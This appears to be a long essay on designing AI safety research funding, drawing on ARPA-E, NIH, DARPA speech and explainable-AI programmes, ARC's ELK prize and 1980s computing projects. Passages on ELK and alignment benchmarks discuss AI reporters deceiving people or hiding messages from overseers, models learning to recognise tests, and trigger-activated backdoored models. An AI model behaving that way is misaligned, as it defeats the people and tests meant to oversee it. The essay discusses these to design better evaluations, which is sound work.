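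Supporters of the agency think these measures don't capture what matters. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020), an ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the comparison left out companies that grew from its university grants, such as the battery firm QuantumScape, then about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that she had counted only firms that already existed when they won the award, so that she was comparing similar firms.

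David Danielson, one of ARPA-E's first programme directors, would judge the agency by the billion-dollar companies it has funded. He counted three, worth a total of $8.5 billion, or about two and a half times what ARPA-E had spent. His investment firm owned part of one of them, QuantumScape. His total includes the full value of companies that had many other backers, and almost half of it came from one firm, Ginkgo Bioworks. Still, if a few enormous successes are supposed to pay for everything else, counting them fits the agency's purpose better than counting patents.

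The latest official review, *Evaluation of ARPA-E's Mission and Goals*, came out in August 2026. In its announcement, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, the National Academies say that the agency's effectiveness depends on its distinctive culture, in which directors serve limited terms and choose projects by their own judgement. That endorses the culture as a whole, but a funder deciding whether to adopt only the directors' discretion still has to rely mainly on evidence from the 165 early projects.

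### When officials chose worse than reviewers

Evidence from biomedical research is less favourable to discretion. In *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (2020), Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness studied postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Outside reviewers score the applicants, but NIH staff and institute leaders can depart from the ranking. Ginther and Heggeness found that the reviewers' recommendations predicted good science and an independent research career better than the officials' choices did.

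Other NIH data are consistent with this. Li and Agha (2015), whose work the National Academies cite, found that among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. But Goldstein and Kearney note that other researchers reanalysed the same grants and found that scores predicted results only near the very top. The National Academies also cite a hiring study in which people whom managers hired despite low test scores left their jobs sooner than people with higher scores.

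Discretion hurts at NIH and does no visible harm at ARPA-E, perhaps partly because success is measured differently at each. A young biologist becomes independent largely by winning more grants, which peer reviewers also score, so NIH reviewers are partly predicting the opinions of people like themselves. ARPA-E, by contrast, wants technologies that most experts may currently doubt.

The officials also have different jobs. An ARPA-E director studies a technical problem at length, writes the call for proposals, reads every proposal and then manages the winners. An NIH official who moves a fellow up the list may be trying to balance fields or serve an institute's priorities, and does not run the fellow's research afterwards. If this explains the difference, a foundation that lets a busy generalist overrule its reviewers should expect results closer to NIH's.

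### Why rare successes are hard to count

Azoulay and colleagues doubt that anyone can count one-in-a-thousand ideas in time to judge an agency. To see why, suppose that ordinary selection finds one transformative project in every 1,000 and that gifted directors find two. Among 165 projects, ordinary selection has a 15% chance of finding at least one and gifted directors have a 28% chance, so most likely neither will find any.

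Across all 1,700 of ARPA-E's projects, ordinary selection would produce 1.7 successes on average, and gifted directors would produce 3.4. But the gifted directors would have two or fewer about a third of the time, and ordinary selection would have three or more about a quarter of the time. So even a record ten times as long could easily mislead an evaluator about the directors' skill. The successes would also take decades to become visible, and no AI safety funder will make 1,700 comparable grants.

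A funder therefore cannot tell from its own breakthroughs whether giving programme directors discretion works, and has to ask instead whether its field resembles those where the ARPA model makes sense.

### Whether safety research fits the model

Azoulay and colleagues' third condition, after measurable goals and an early-stage technology, is that obstacles keep private firms from putting good ideas into use. New energy technologies, for example, need a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers from the start. New drugs have an easier path because large companies routinely buy the start-ups that develop them.

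Three safety agendas fare very differently against these conditions:

| Agenda | Measurable goals | Early technology | Obstacles to private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about software | Yes, such as the share of chosen programs with proved security properties | Yes, and improving fast | Moderate, since many firms want secure software |
| Debate between AI systems | Only where people already know the right answers | Yes, but nobody can test it on superhuman systems | High, since few developers could use it and none has to |
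| A theory of how networks learn | Few that matter for safety | Mostly science so far | High, since nobody buys a theory |

Software proofs fit the first two conditions best, but they have the weakest claim to special funding because companies already have reasons to pay for them. ARIA's director used his discretion to cancel a contest for a similar reason. Theory badly needs outside money, but a director could not set quarterly targets for it without inventing numbers that have little to do with safety.

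Research on debate is hard to manage with performance targets. A director could require honest debaters to win 90% of the time on questions with known answers, and end projects that fall short. This would focus effort well, as ARPA-E's target of $100 per kilowatt-hour did for grid storage. But a debate method could reach 90% and still fail with a much more capable system, whereas ARPA-E's target was itself the low cost it wanted. Reacting strongly to bad results makes sense for batteries, but in debate research it would reward teams for fitting their method to the test.

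Adoption also requires demand, which the ARPA model does not supply. ARPA-E has a team to help its projects reach the market, but its start-ups still had no clear commercial advantage. Arunava Majumdar, the agency's first director, told Physics Today that an inventor "needs a place to sell" and that creating demand was the government's job. A safety method likewise needs developers who will use it or a regulator who will require it, and a programme director does not control either.

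So only parts of speculative safety research meet the conditions. A funder can still choose projects the way ARPA-E does without copying its milestones. But ARPA-E's programme directors can take risks on projects partly because they can fix or end them later, so a funder without reliable milestones should make its first grants smaller.

The preference for proposals with a champion should transfer well to AI safety, because reviewers there disagree so widely. A funder could promise to seriously consider any proposal that one informed reviewer rates at the top. Goldstein and Kearney note that the Gates Foundation already uses champions in its Grand Challenges Explorations grants. Because the field is so small, the funder would have to check that the champion is not the applicant's collaborator or from the same school of thought.

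ARPA-E's indifference to detractors is more dangerous to copy. If the agency ignores a reviewer's correct warning that a battery will never work, it loses the grant money. But a funder that ignores a correct warning that a safety method will appear to work and then fail may do harm. A director should be free to overrule reviewers who find an idea implausible, but should have to respond in writing to any who think its success would mislead people.

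Relying on one director's judgement is also riskier in AI safety than at ARPA-E. ARPA-E employs about 15 directors at a time, from different technical backgrounds, so each one's blind spots affect only a few programmes. Before a director can launch a programme, colleagues criticise the idea in meetings, and several former directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a pitch was for nobody to challenge it. A small foundation's only technical grantmaker has no technical colleagues to challenge their ideas, and every grant rests on their assumptions. The foundation could appoint two people with opposed views and give each a separate budget, so that each could decide quickly without the other's agreement.

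An AI safety funder could also collect the evidence that ARPA-E lacks. Reviewers would score every proposal before the director chose, and the funder would give small grants to a few randomly chosen proposals that scored well but that the director had rejected. After two years, outsiders could compare the work without knowing which projects the director had picked. The sample would be too small to reveal rare breakthroughs, but the comparison could show whether the director was regularly turning down better research than they funded.

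## Competing teams and shared tests at DARPA

A funder can set rival teams the same test and compare their scores instead of relying on one director's judgement. DARPA did this for speech recognition in the 1970s, when researchers disagreed about how a computer could understand speech, much as safety researchers now disagree about alignment. DARPA's closest precedent for a safety agenda came more than forty years later, when it funded research on explaining AI systems' decisions.

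### A target that outsiders could check

In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, wrote that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. Funders had reason to listen because a committee he chaired had already ended US government support for machine translation for over a decade, according to KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, asked a group led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University whether a useful speech system was feasible.

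The group considered a system that would understand 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973, but concluded that three years was too short. It thought a more modest system had a reasonable chance of success in five years. The table compares the targets for the modest system with the results of Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon system that met them. The figures come from KubeDojo and from Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Reddy led Carnegie Mellon's speech research.

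| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% |
| Speakers | Many, all cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Tuning for each speaker | Slight | 20–30 sentences |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million |

Semantic error is the share of sentences that a system misinterprets badly enough to take the wrong action, so harmless misheard words don't count.

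The Speech Understanding Research programme ran from 1971 to 1976. Carnegie Mellon, the research firm BBN, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the research institute SRI all worked on systems, but the number of designs shrank during the programme. By November 1975, according to the record of an ARPA workshop, SDC and SRI were presenting a joint design. Four systems reached the final demonstration in September 1976, two of them from Carnegie Mellon.

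### Why Harpy won

Carnegie Mellon's main effort was Hearsay-II, not Harpy. Hearsay-II had separate modules for sounds, words, grammar and meaning, which wrote hypotheses to a shared "blackboard" and corrected each other's errors. Its design looked much more like understanding than Harpy's did. Harpy, largely the work of doctoral student Bruce Lowerre, combined all the permitted sentences and their pronunciations into one network in advance, then searched for the path that best matched the sound.

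The idea came from two earlier systems at the same university. Hearsay-I, from 1972, got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, got 51% wrong. Dragon used a single network with a probability for each step, but it searched every path and ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I. Harpy kept the network, dropped the probabilities, and at each point followed only the paths close to the best one.

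Reddy says the group ran its research in much the same way, pursuing a few promising designs at once and carrying forward what worked. A designer faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, so there were millions of possible systems, and nobody could judge one choice apart from the rest. The group therefore built several throwaway systems instead of perfecting one. If a funder had made Carnegie Mellon commit to its favourite design in 1973, it would probably have missed out on the winning system.

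Hearsay-II had a semantic error of 16% with the same simple grammar as Harpy, and 26% with a more complex one. Reddy describes its accuracy as similar to Harpy's, but because both were scored on the same measure, readers can see that it made about three times as many errors. Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the programme reported that BBN's system understood 44% of its test sentences and SDC's understood 24%.

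The contest was less equal than these scores suggest, because contractors chose different tasks. Klatt's figures show that BBN's grammar allowed almost 200 possible next words at a typical point in a sentence, against roughly 30 for Harpy's. Both systems met the vocabulary target with about 1,000 words, but BBN's task was much harder. Researchers at IBM later called vocabulary size "practically useless" as a measure of difficulty and proposed perplexity instead, which is roughly the number of words that could plausibly come next.

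The IBM group, which worked without ARPA money, also estimated probabilities like the ones Harpy had dropped, using large amounts of recorded speech. That approach later dominated speech recognition for decades. The 1976 test identified the best working system, but it did not account for how much an idea would improve with more data and faster computers. A safety funder running a similar contest should keep some money for agendas that lose but are improving, or whose main obstacle is likely to shrink.

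### Why support ended, and how it came back

DARPA did not build on Harpy's success, and its support for speech research lapsed for about ten years. One likely reason is that the target described a laboratory prototype. Harpy took 80 seconds to process each second of speech, cost about $5 a sentence, and worked only with an artificial grammar and a microphone close to the mouth. Reddy conceded that its methods would not easily extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words.

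During the Vietnam War, Congress had also begun to require that military research have a direct and apparent link to a specific military function, and Azoulay and colleagues describe how DARPA's work became more closely tied to missions during the 1970s. The study group's 1971 definition of success did not commit the agency to fund further work. A funder that sets a target should also say what it will do if a team meets it.

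Speech funding returned in the mid-1980s, while DARPA was also running Strategic Computing, a much larger AI programme. The programme manager Charles Wayne won support for it by emphasising evaluation, and Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think no other kind of programme could have been funded in America at the time. His method, now known as the common task, worked as follows:

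- The agency consulted researchers, then published a detailed definition of the task and a plan for scoring it before work began.
- Every team got the same training data and the same scoring software, which the US standards institute, NIST, wrote and maintained.
- NIST kept the final test data secret until each public evaluation.
- Teams had to explain their methods to DARPA and to one another when the results came out.

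The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) presents these rules as an answer to Pierce, who had accused the field of "glamour and deceit". Secret data made it harder to tune a system to the test, and a neutral scorer stopped contractors from choosing an easy grammar. Teams shared their methods, so a losing team could adopt the winner's idea by the next round, and the funder therefore did not have to bet on one organisation.

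Some researchers hated the shared tests. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020) record the complaint that the constant testing was "like being in first grade again", but conclude that it worked. When nobody knows the right paradigm, though, Zollman's simulations suggest that teams that see every result may all abandon a slower approach too early.

### Explaining AI to its users

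The Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes its aim as AI that people could understand and "appropriately trust". Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams used models with a structure people can read, some altered deep networks to produce explanations, and others fitted a simpler model to the behaviour of an opaque one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) had divided the problems into data analysis, where an analyst must decide whether to accept a recommendation, and autonomy, where an operator oversees a machine that acts on its own.

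By 2021 the programme's studies of explanations had involved 12,700 participants. About 1,900 worked under a researcher's supervision, and the rest completed experiments on their own, many of them online. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a summary by Turek, the DARPA manager in charge, reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

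These findings are useful, but DARPA could not use them to rank the three approaches, because the teams ran different tests and XAI had no equivalent of the 10% error target. Radiologists looked at chest scans, other participants judged self-driving cars, and some teams measured trust while others measured accuracy.

Several of its measures also captured the aim only indirectly. In a study of collapsed lungs, radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain the AI could predict its answer better than they could diagnose the condition. This shows they had learned how the system behaved, which helps only if they also notice when it is wrong. Turek also lists increased trust as a benefit of letting users advise a driving system. Greater trust is dangerous if the car is unreliable, so a team that maximised trust could have made users less safe.

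One XAI team, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), reported less encouraging results. They found that explanations had to be closely tailored to each situation, and that many agents that appeared to perform well were too brittle to explain. People also formed badly mistaken ideas of how an AI worked and were slow to give them up.

Researchers have since become more sceptical of some popular explanation methods, especially heat maps that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the trained weights of image classifiers and found that some of these methods still produced much the same map. A user might find such a map convincing even though it reveals almost nothing about what the network learned. Many safety researchers now look for mechanistic explanations, which trace the computations inside a network and make predictions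 that experiments can refute.

XAI's most relevant result for safety came from a test with a known answer. A Carnegie Mellon team built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, in which someone has planted a backdoor that causes errors whenever a certain pattern appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors. The testers knew which classifiers they had poisoned, so they didn't have to ask users whether the explanation felt helpful.

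### A prize without a shared test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, ran a very different contest in early 2022. It offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

*Core assumptions of ELK* explains ARC's standard example, a vault with a diamond inside. An AI system controls the vault and predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the cameras showing a false picture of the diamond. The system's internal model may represent the theft even though a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

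Engineers could train a "reporter" to answer questions about that internal model, but they could grade its answers only in cases where people know what happened. A reporter that accurately conveys the information in the model would get full marks, but so would one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers would differ only when the video misleads people, and then the engineers could not tell which answer is right.

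Entrants had to propose a way of training the honest reporter. The judges then looked for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the method would produce the other kind of reporter. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample already on ARC's list, so that the judges needed a new one to defeat it. According to Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning proposal earned at least $5,000, and a promising idea new to ARC could earn $50,000.

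The most common winning approach was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, because false answers should be less useful. In the simplest version, the reporter could cheat by hiding the information the other AI needed in its choice of words while misleading people. Entrants responded by restricting the wording, and the judges then also had to assume that the reporter could hide its message in details nobody could check, such as events on the far side of the moon. Proposals that forced the judges to make this assumption won prizes.

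Another entrant suggested penalising a reporter whose answers changed a lot when the world had changed only a little. The judges replied that the AI might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes it very slightly but reverses its meaning, so the penalty could fall on the honest reporter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize and paid out $274,000. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won a $50,000 prize or solved the problem. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that most submissions explored approaches the judges had already considered, and that the judges had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The 197 entries therefore amounted to far fewer independent bets. ARC had defined the problem, told entrants which directions looked promising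 and judged the results, so it probably discouraged anyone who thought it was the wrong problem.

The contest was better at introducing people to the subject, one of its main purposes. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended it because entrants needed little background and had to make only one move in a game. The winners also included established researchers such as Krakovna. ARC still treats the underlying problem as open. *Returning to ARC*, a note by its executive director, describes the current agenda as an "ambitious bet" on finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect misalignment.

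Judging by counterexample suits high-stakes settings, because a method cannot win by behaving well on average. But it yields no score, so a single counterexample rules out a method that would fail in one realistic case out of a thousand just as it rules out one that would fail in half of them. ARC said that its difficult cases might or might not arise in practice. The judges also admitted that their standards were inconsistent, and warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. A funder could not safely have used these results to decide which agendas should get a larger grant.

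### How much a test has to track the goal

A simple model shows what a funder gains from competition. Suppose that teams' test scores and their true merit both follow a bell curve, and that *r* is the correlation between the two. If the funder picks the highest scorer among *n* teams, the winner's expected merit is

*r* × *m*

where *m* is the average top score among *n* teams, in standard deviations above the mean. It is about 1.03 for four teams and 1.63 for twelve.

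| Correlation between score and merit | Winner's merit with 4 teams | Winner's merit with 12 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| −0.2 | −0.21 | −0.33 |

A test with a correlation of 0.2 would give the funder a worse winner from a thousand teams, on average, than a test with a correlation of 0.8 would from four. If the correlation is negative, each extra team makes the choice worse on average, because the winner is likely to be even better at the wrong thing. This could happen if the test rewarded systems that looked honest and the best deceivers looked the most honest.

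The correlation can also fall during a contest. Harpy's developers could meet their target by narrowing the grammar, but they still had to make some progress because the system had to interpret real speech. A safety team might raise its score without making any progress, by teaching a model to recognise the test.

*r* can also differ between comparisons. A test on current language models might rank two debate methods well but be useless for comparing debate with a mathematical theory of learning, since the theorists may have nothing to run. The funder would do better to divide its money between paradigms by judgement first, then use tests to choose among teams within each.

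### Which alignment tests could serve

Researchers already have some public tests of alignment. Anthropic chose measurable failures for its work on automating alignment research. Its examples of benchmarks are MASK (2025) for deception and HarmBench (2024) for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Anthropic says success is much harder to measure in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks too hard for people to judge.

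MASK asks a model a question in a neutral way to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. This separates lying from ignorance, an advance over tests that only count false statements. But a model that also hides its belief when asked neutrally would pass, which is the case ELK was about. HarmBench measures how often a set of attacks gets a model to help with something harmful. A model can score well by refusing too many requests, and a good score is weak evidence of how the model would respond to new attacks or what it would do on its own initiative.

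Another candidate measures how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result with weak supervision − supervisor's own result) ÷ (strong model's best result − supervisor's own result)

If a weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 81% under that supervisor but could reach 90% with correct training answers, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that developed their own ideas and sent them to a server, which returned a PGR for each. This comes close to DARPA's common task because it uses one number and a separate scorer. But researchers can calculate PGR only on questions with known answers. A method could also get a high PGR by exploiting the kind of mistakes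 a small model makes, which may differ from the mistakes people make.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, listed by the training programme MATS, tries to compare debate and rival methods of supervision on one scale. For each method, it measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. This is probably the closest thing to a shared test across safety agendas, since it applies to any method in which a judge rewards an AI's argument. Like the PGR, it works only on questions with known answers.

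A funder could avoid part of this difficulty by planting the faults itself, as the testers of poisoned classifiers did. MATS also lists an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared. The models became broadly misaligned, but only when the trigger was present, so anyone who didn't know the trigger would see nothing wrong. A neutral body could prepare a secret set of such models, mix in some sound ones, and ask rival teams to identify the faulty ones. It would score false alarms as well as missed faults, and replace the models after each round.

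Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own, and a detector that works on today's models may fail on a system that hides its aims. The funder could gauge the first problem by having several independent groups plant faults in different ways, then checking whether teams that do well on one group's models also do well on another's. If they don't, the scores mostly reflect how the faults were made, and the funder should not base the next grants on them.

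## The Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing

DARPA's speech researchers could try several designs because each one was cheap to replace. Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing, two much larger programmes of the 1980s, were harder to revise. Both sought machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, reason and understand language, and neither achieved it. Japan committed to one paradigm and gave the work to a central institute. DARPA funded many kinds of research at once and expected the results to combine in military machines.

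### One institute and one language

In the 1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry helped the country's manufacturers dominate the market for memory chips, and it hoped to repeat this success with computers. It also wanted to answer the charge that Japan only copied American technology, according to Carl Hewitt's *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009). Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) between 1982 and 1992. The project employed about 100 young engineers. Its central institute, ICOT, took its staff from the computer manufacturers and other electronics firms that were its members.

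ICOT chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given a list of parents and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a logic program can find anyone's grandparents without further instructions. *Research and development*, a 1986 paper from the project, calls logic programming a possible unifying principle for computer science, with a role in linguistics and AI. The researchers planned to build hardware and software around a single "kernel language" derived from Prolog, the best-known logic language.

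ICOT did revise its design once, but only within logic programming. Prolog searches through alternatives automatically, and ICOT gave up this feature when it designed KL1, a language for parallel machines, which divide work among many processors. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) notes that the researchers hoped to recover the search later, but KL1 kept its basic character until the project ended.

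### Why the machines found few users

According to the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, ICOT's parallel machine could perform 100 million logical inferences a second. But Hewitt writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that Japanese companies refused to turn the institute's hardware into products. Hewitt was a critic of ICOT's approach, but the refusal is still informative because these companies had sent staff to the institute and knew the machines well.

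One likely reason is that ordinary computers were improving so quickly. Suppose their speed doubles every two years, and engineers design a special machine ten times faster than anything on sale. If it takes four years to build, ordinary computers will be four times faster by then, so its lead will have shrunk to 2.5 times. The lead will disappear less than three years later. In general, a machine that starts *k* times faster than its rivals stays ahead for

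*d* × log₂ *k* years

where *d* is the number of years in which the rivals double their speed, and the clock starts when the engineers fix the design. A design twenty times faster would have stayed ahead only two years longer than one ten times faster.

Faster rivals probably don't fully explain the failure. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* records that ICOT announced the free release of its software in 1992, and that a follow-on project then adapted KL1 to ordinary Unix machines. This removed the need for special hardware, but the project still failed commercially.

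Logic programming was also the wrong paradigm for much of what the project had promised. *A Constraint and Object Oriented Fifth Generation Programming Language and its Compiler* (2022) points out that the project failed to deliver machine translation and pattern recognition, where neural networks later succeeded. A logic program needs someone to write the rules, and nobody can write all the rules for recognising a face. But a neural-network project launched in 1982 might have missed the same ten-year deadline, because it would have lacked the data and computing power that later made the method work.

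ICOT's structure made either mistake harder to correct. A shared kernel language, KL1, helped the hardware and software teams build compatible parts, but it also meant that abandoning logic programming would have wasted most of their work. Specialists in logic programming were also unlikely to recommend doing so. A tenth of the budget, about $42 million, could have paid for a rival group with its own leadership and no stake in KL1.

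### Success on the project's own terms

The project's defenders judge it by a narrower goal. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, describes the aim as technology for logical inference on parallel computers, which ICOT produced. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praises the project for showing that logic could serve as an efficient framework for designing machines and software together. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* ranks the work with the best in the world. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* also credits the project with results in parallel databases and automated theorem proving, and with valuable expertise in computer design.

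These are real achievements, although the evaluators were not all outsiders. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) says that Tick had held a grant to work at ICOT for a year and had an insider's view. More importantly, an expert in logic programming can judge whether a team has built a good inference machine without knowing whether inference machines will lead to general intelligence. A safety funder has the same problem if it asks only specialists in formal proof to evaluate an agenda that aims to make AI safe through proof. It needs separate reviewers to judge whether the proofs would make a dangerous system safe.

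Training is a weaker justification for the Fifth Generation project, given its cost. Researchers took their skills to Japanese companies, but the project spent about $4 million for every young engineer it employed. The true cost per person trained was lower because visitors and company staff also learned from the project, but a funder that mainly wanted to train people could have supported far more of them through fellowships.

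### Strategic Computing's chain of dependencies

Congress's alarm at the Japanese project helped DARPA win money for its own programme. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the programme's cost at almost exactly $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. They began their history under contract to DARPA, but never got full access to its records, and the agency withdrew its support before they finished.

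Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would make faster computers possible, and these would run better AI software, which would produce machine intelligence. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on adding three military applications. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought research was too uncertain for anyone to specify applications in advance, while Cooper saw that DARPA needed them to get a larger budget.

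| Application | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the army | Drive itself on and off roads | Averaged 14 km/h in a 1987 road test; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate, for the air force | Advise pilots on threats, tactics and faults | Impressive demonstration in 1988, but no operational system by 2000 |
| Battle Management, for the navy | Help commanders to assess and deploy their forces | Fleet staff used it routinely; one 15-hour job took 90 minutes |

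DARPA spread its money much more widely than Japan did, with 153 projects at 91 institutions by 1987. But many of these projects had to succeed together for an application to work. Suppose a vehicle needs new vision software, new planning software and a new computer, and each has an independent 50% chance of being ready in time. The chance of getting all three is 12.5%, while the chance of at least one is 87.5%. A programme like this will often produce useful parts but no vehicle, which is close to what happened.

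ARIA's gatekeeper has the same weakness, because all three of its parts have to work. A funder can reduce the risk by choosing components that would be useful on their own. For example, a verifier that also finds bugs in ordinary software is worth having even if nobody builds the gatekeeper.

### How demonstrations crowded out research

DARPA required the Autonomous Land Vehicle to show progress before the research it relied on had begun to produce results. In 1983, DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, hundreds or thousands of times more than computers could then perform. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract to build the vehicle in August 1984. Most of the vision researchers did not get their contracts until 1985 or 1986, but DARPA added an early demonstration in May 1985, so Martin Marietta bought most of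 the components off the shelf.

The vehicle passed that test, covering about a kilometre of road at walking pace. Vision then proved much harder than anyone on the project had expected. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the road caused errors in the system, and methods that worked on flat ground failed on hills or bends. Martin Marietta's engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, which left little time for outside researchers to try risky ideas on the vehicle.

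Carnegie Mellon's researchers asked for a vehicle of their own, and Ronald Ohlander, DARPA's manager for AI, supported them. Their NavLab, a converted van, ran slowly at first and had no public timetable to meet. The van outlasted the official vehicle by years. A successor reached 62 miles per hour using neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely discounted, and a later one ran on an ordinary notebook computer. The official vehicle's first phase cost more than $13 million, whereas Carnegie Mellon had offered to build two vans for less than $1.2 million. The van accounted for only part of the university's research costs, but it was a cheap way to keep other options open.

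Pilot's Associate failed for a different reason. After the 1988 demonstration, DARPA came under pressure to deliver finished products and told the air force to stop experimenting and use available computers. The final version passed its official test in 1992, but Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered it a failure.

Battle Management had an easier technical problem, because expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) were better at planning than computers were at seeing. It also had committed users in the naval staff, who tried each prototype next to their headquarters with real data and asked for changes. The army showed little interest in the land vehicle. Both differences probably helped the navy's system, but three applications are too few to show which mattered more.

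### The move from AI to parallel computing

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that more money would produce machine intelligence. He thought DARPA should wait for a promising opportunity, as a surfer waits for a wave, instead of pursuing a fixed goal. He cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 and put what he could into parallel computing. But he increased funding for speech recognition, which was making important progress, and for NavLab, partly because of the prestige of Takeo Kanade, a Carnegie Mellon professor on the project.

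Computer speed is easy to measure, so parallel computing projects had an early sign of progress that most AI projects lacked. Stephen Squires, who managed this work, gave small sums to new designs and larger ones to those that kept improving as engineers added processors. This staged funding helped produce several working machines. In May 1991 one of them, from Intel, set a speed record of 8.6 billion calculations a second, two months after a DARPA-backed rival set the previous record.

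But speed gradually replaced the original goal. Most AI programs ran one logical step at a time, so they were hard to divide among thousands of processors. When Congress cut the budget in 1986, Squires reduced spending on prototype machines by less than 4% and on the rest of his programme, including software tools, by 86%. In 1993 Congress's auditors complained that DARPA had overemphasised hardware while the software remained too primitive to make such machines useful. By then DARPA had redirected the work towards scientific problems that suited the machines, such as climate modelling.

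DARPA never described this change as the end of its pursuit of machine intelligence. It published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, and Congress never asked for a full account. The change made good use of the technology that was advancing, but it also let the agency avoid saying that the original plan had failed. A safety funder that switches goals should publish a separate assessment of the old goal, or other funders may pay to repeat the same work.

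### What two failures can establish

Both programmes failed to achieve machine intelligence, so their structures are unlikely to be the main reason. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of DARPA's goals were premature. If so, even a perfectly designed programme might have failed.

The programmes' structures may have had more effect on what they left behind. DARPA's programme produced speech recognition, military planning software and faster parallel computers, while ICOT's results were mostly useful to people who already wanted logic programming. But DARPA spent more than twice as much, in a country where many other programmes and companies were advancing the same technologies. The evidence is also uneven, because Roland and Shiman could consult internal files on DARPA's mistakes, whereas much of the evidence on ICOT comes from participants and committed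 critics. Nobody ran a second Fifth Generation project with several paradigms, so funders can use the comparison to identify possible risks but not to measure them.

Both programmes were right that parallel computing would be important. Even Hewitt credits ICOT with recognising this, and today's neural networks depend on highly parallel chips. But the insight became useful only with different software and much more progress in ordinary hardware. A funder can therefore be right about one component of a bet and still lose the bet by tying that component to the wrong paradigm or deadline.

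General progress also did much less harm where the funder had bought specialised equipment rather than designed it. DARPA supplied its researchers with computers designed for Lisp, a popular AI language, just as the field was moving to general-purpose workstations, but it soon bought workstations instead. ICOT could not switch so easily because it had designed its machines and its language together. ARIA's director avoided the problem by cancelling an award before the work began. A funder can also ask each team which of its results would gain value and which would lose value if general-purpose AI became much better.

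### What changes of director did

Azoulay and colleagues write that fixed terms bring new ideas into ARPA agencies, but that high turnover makes an agency's culture hard to maintain. Both effects occurred in Strategic Computing. In ten years DARPA had six permanent directors, and the computing office had four before it split in two in 1991.

| Head of computing office | Main change |
|---|---|
| Robert Kahn, to 1985 | Followed promising results, with no detailed plan for combining them |
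| Saul Amarel, 1985–87 | Favoured AI systems for particular tasks over general-purpose ones |
| Jacob Schwartz, 1987–89 | Cut AI and backed parallel computing |
| Barry Boehm, 1989–91 | Restored money for AI and chose smaller, more realistic applications |

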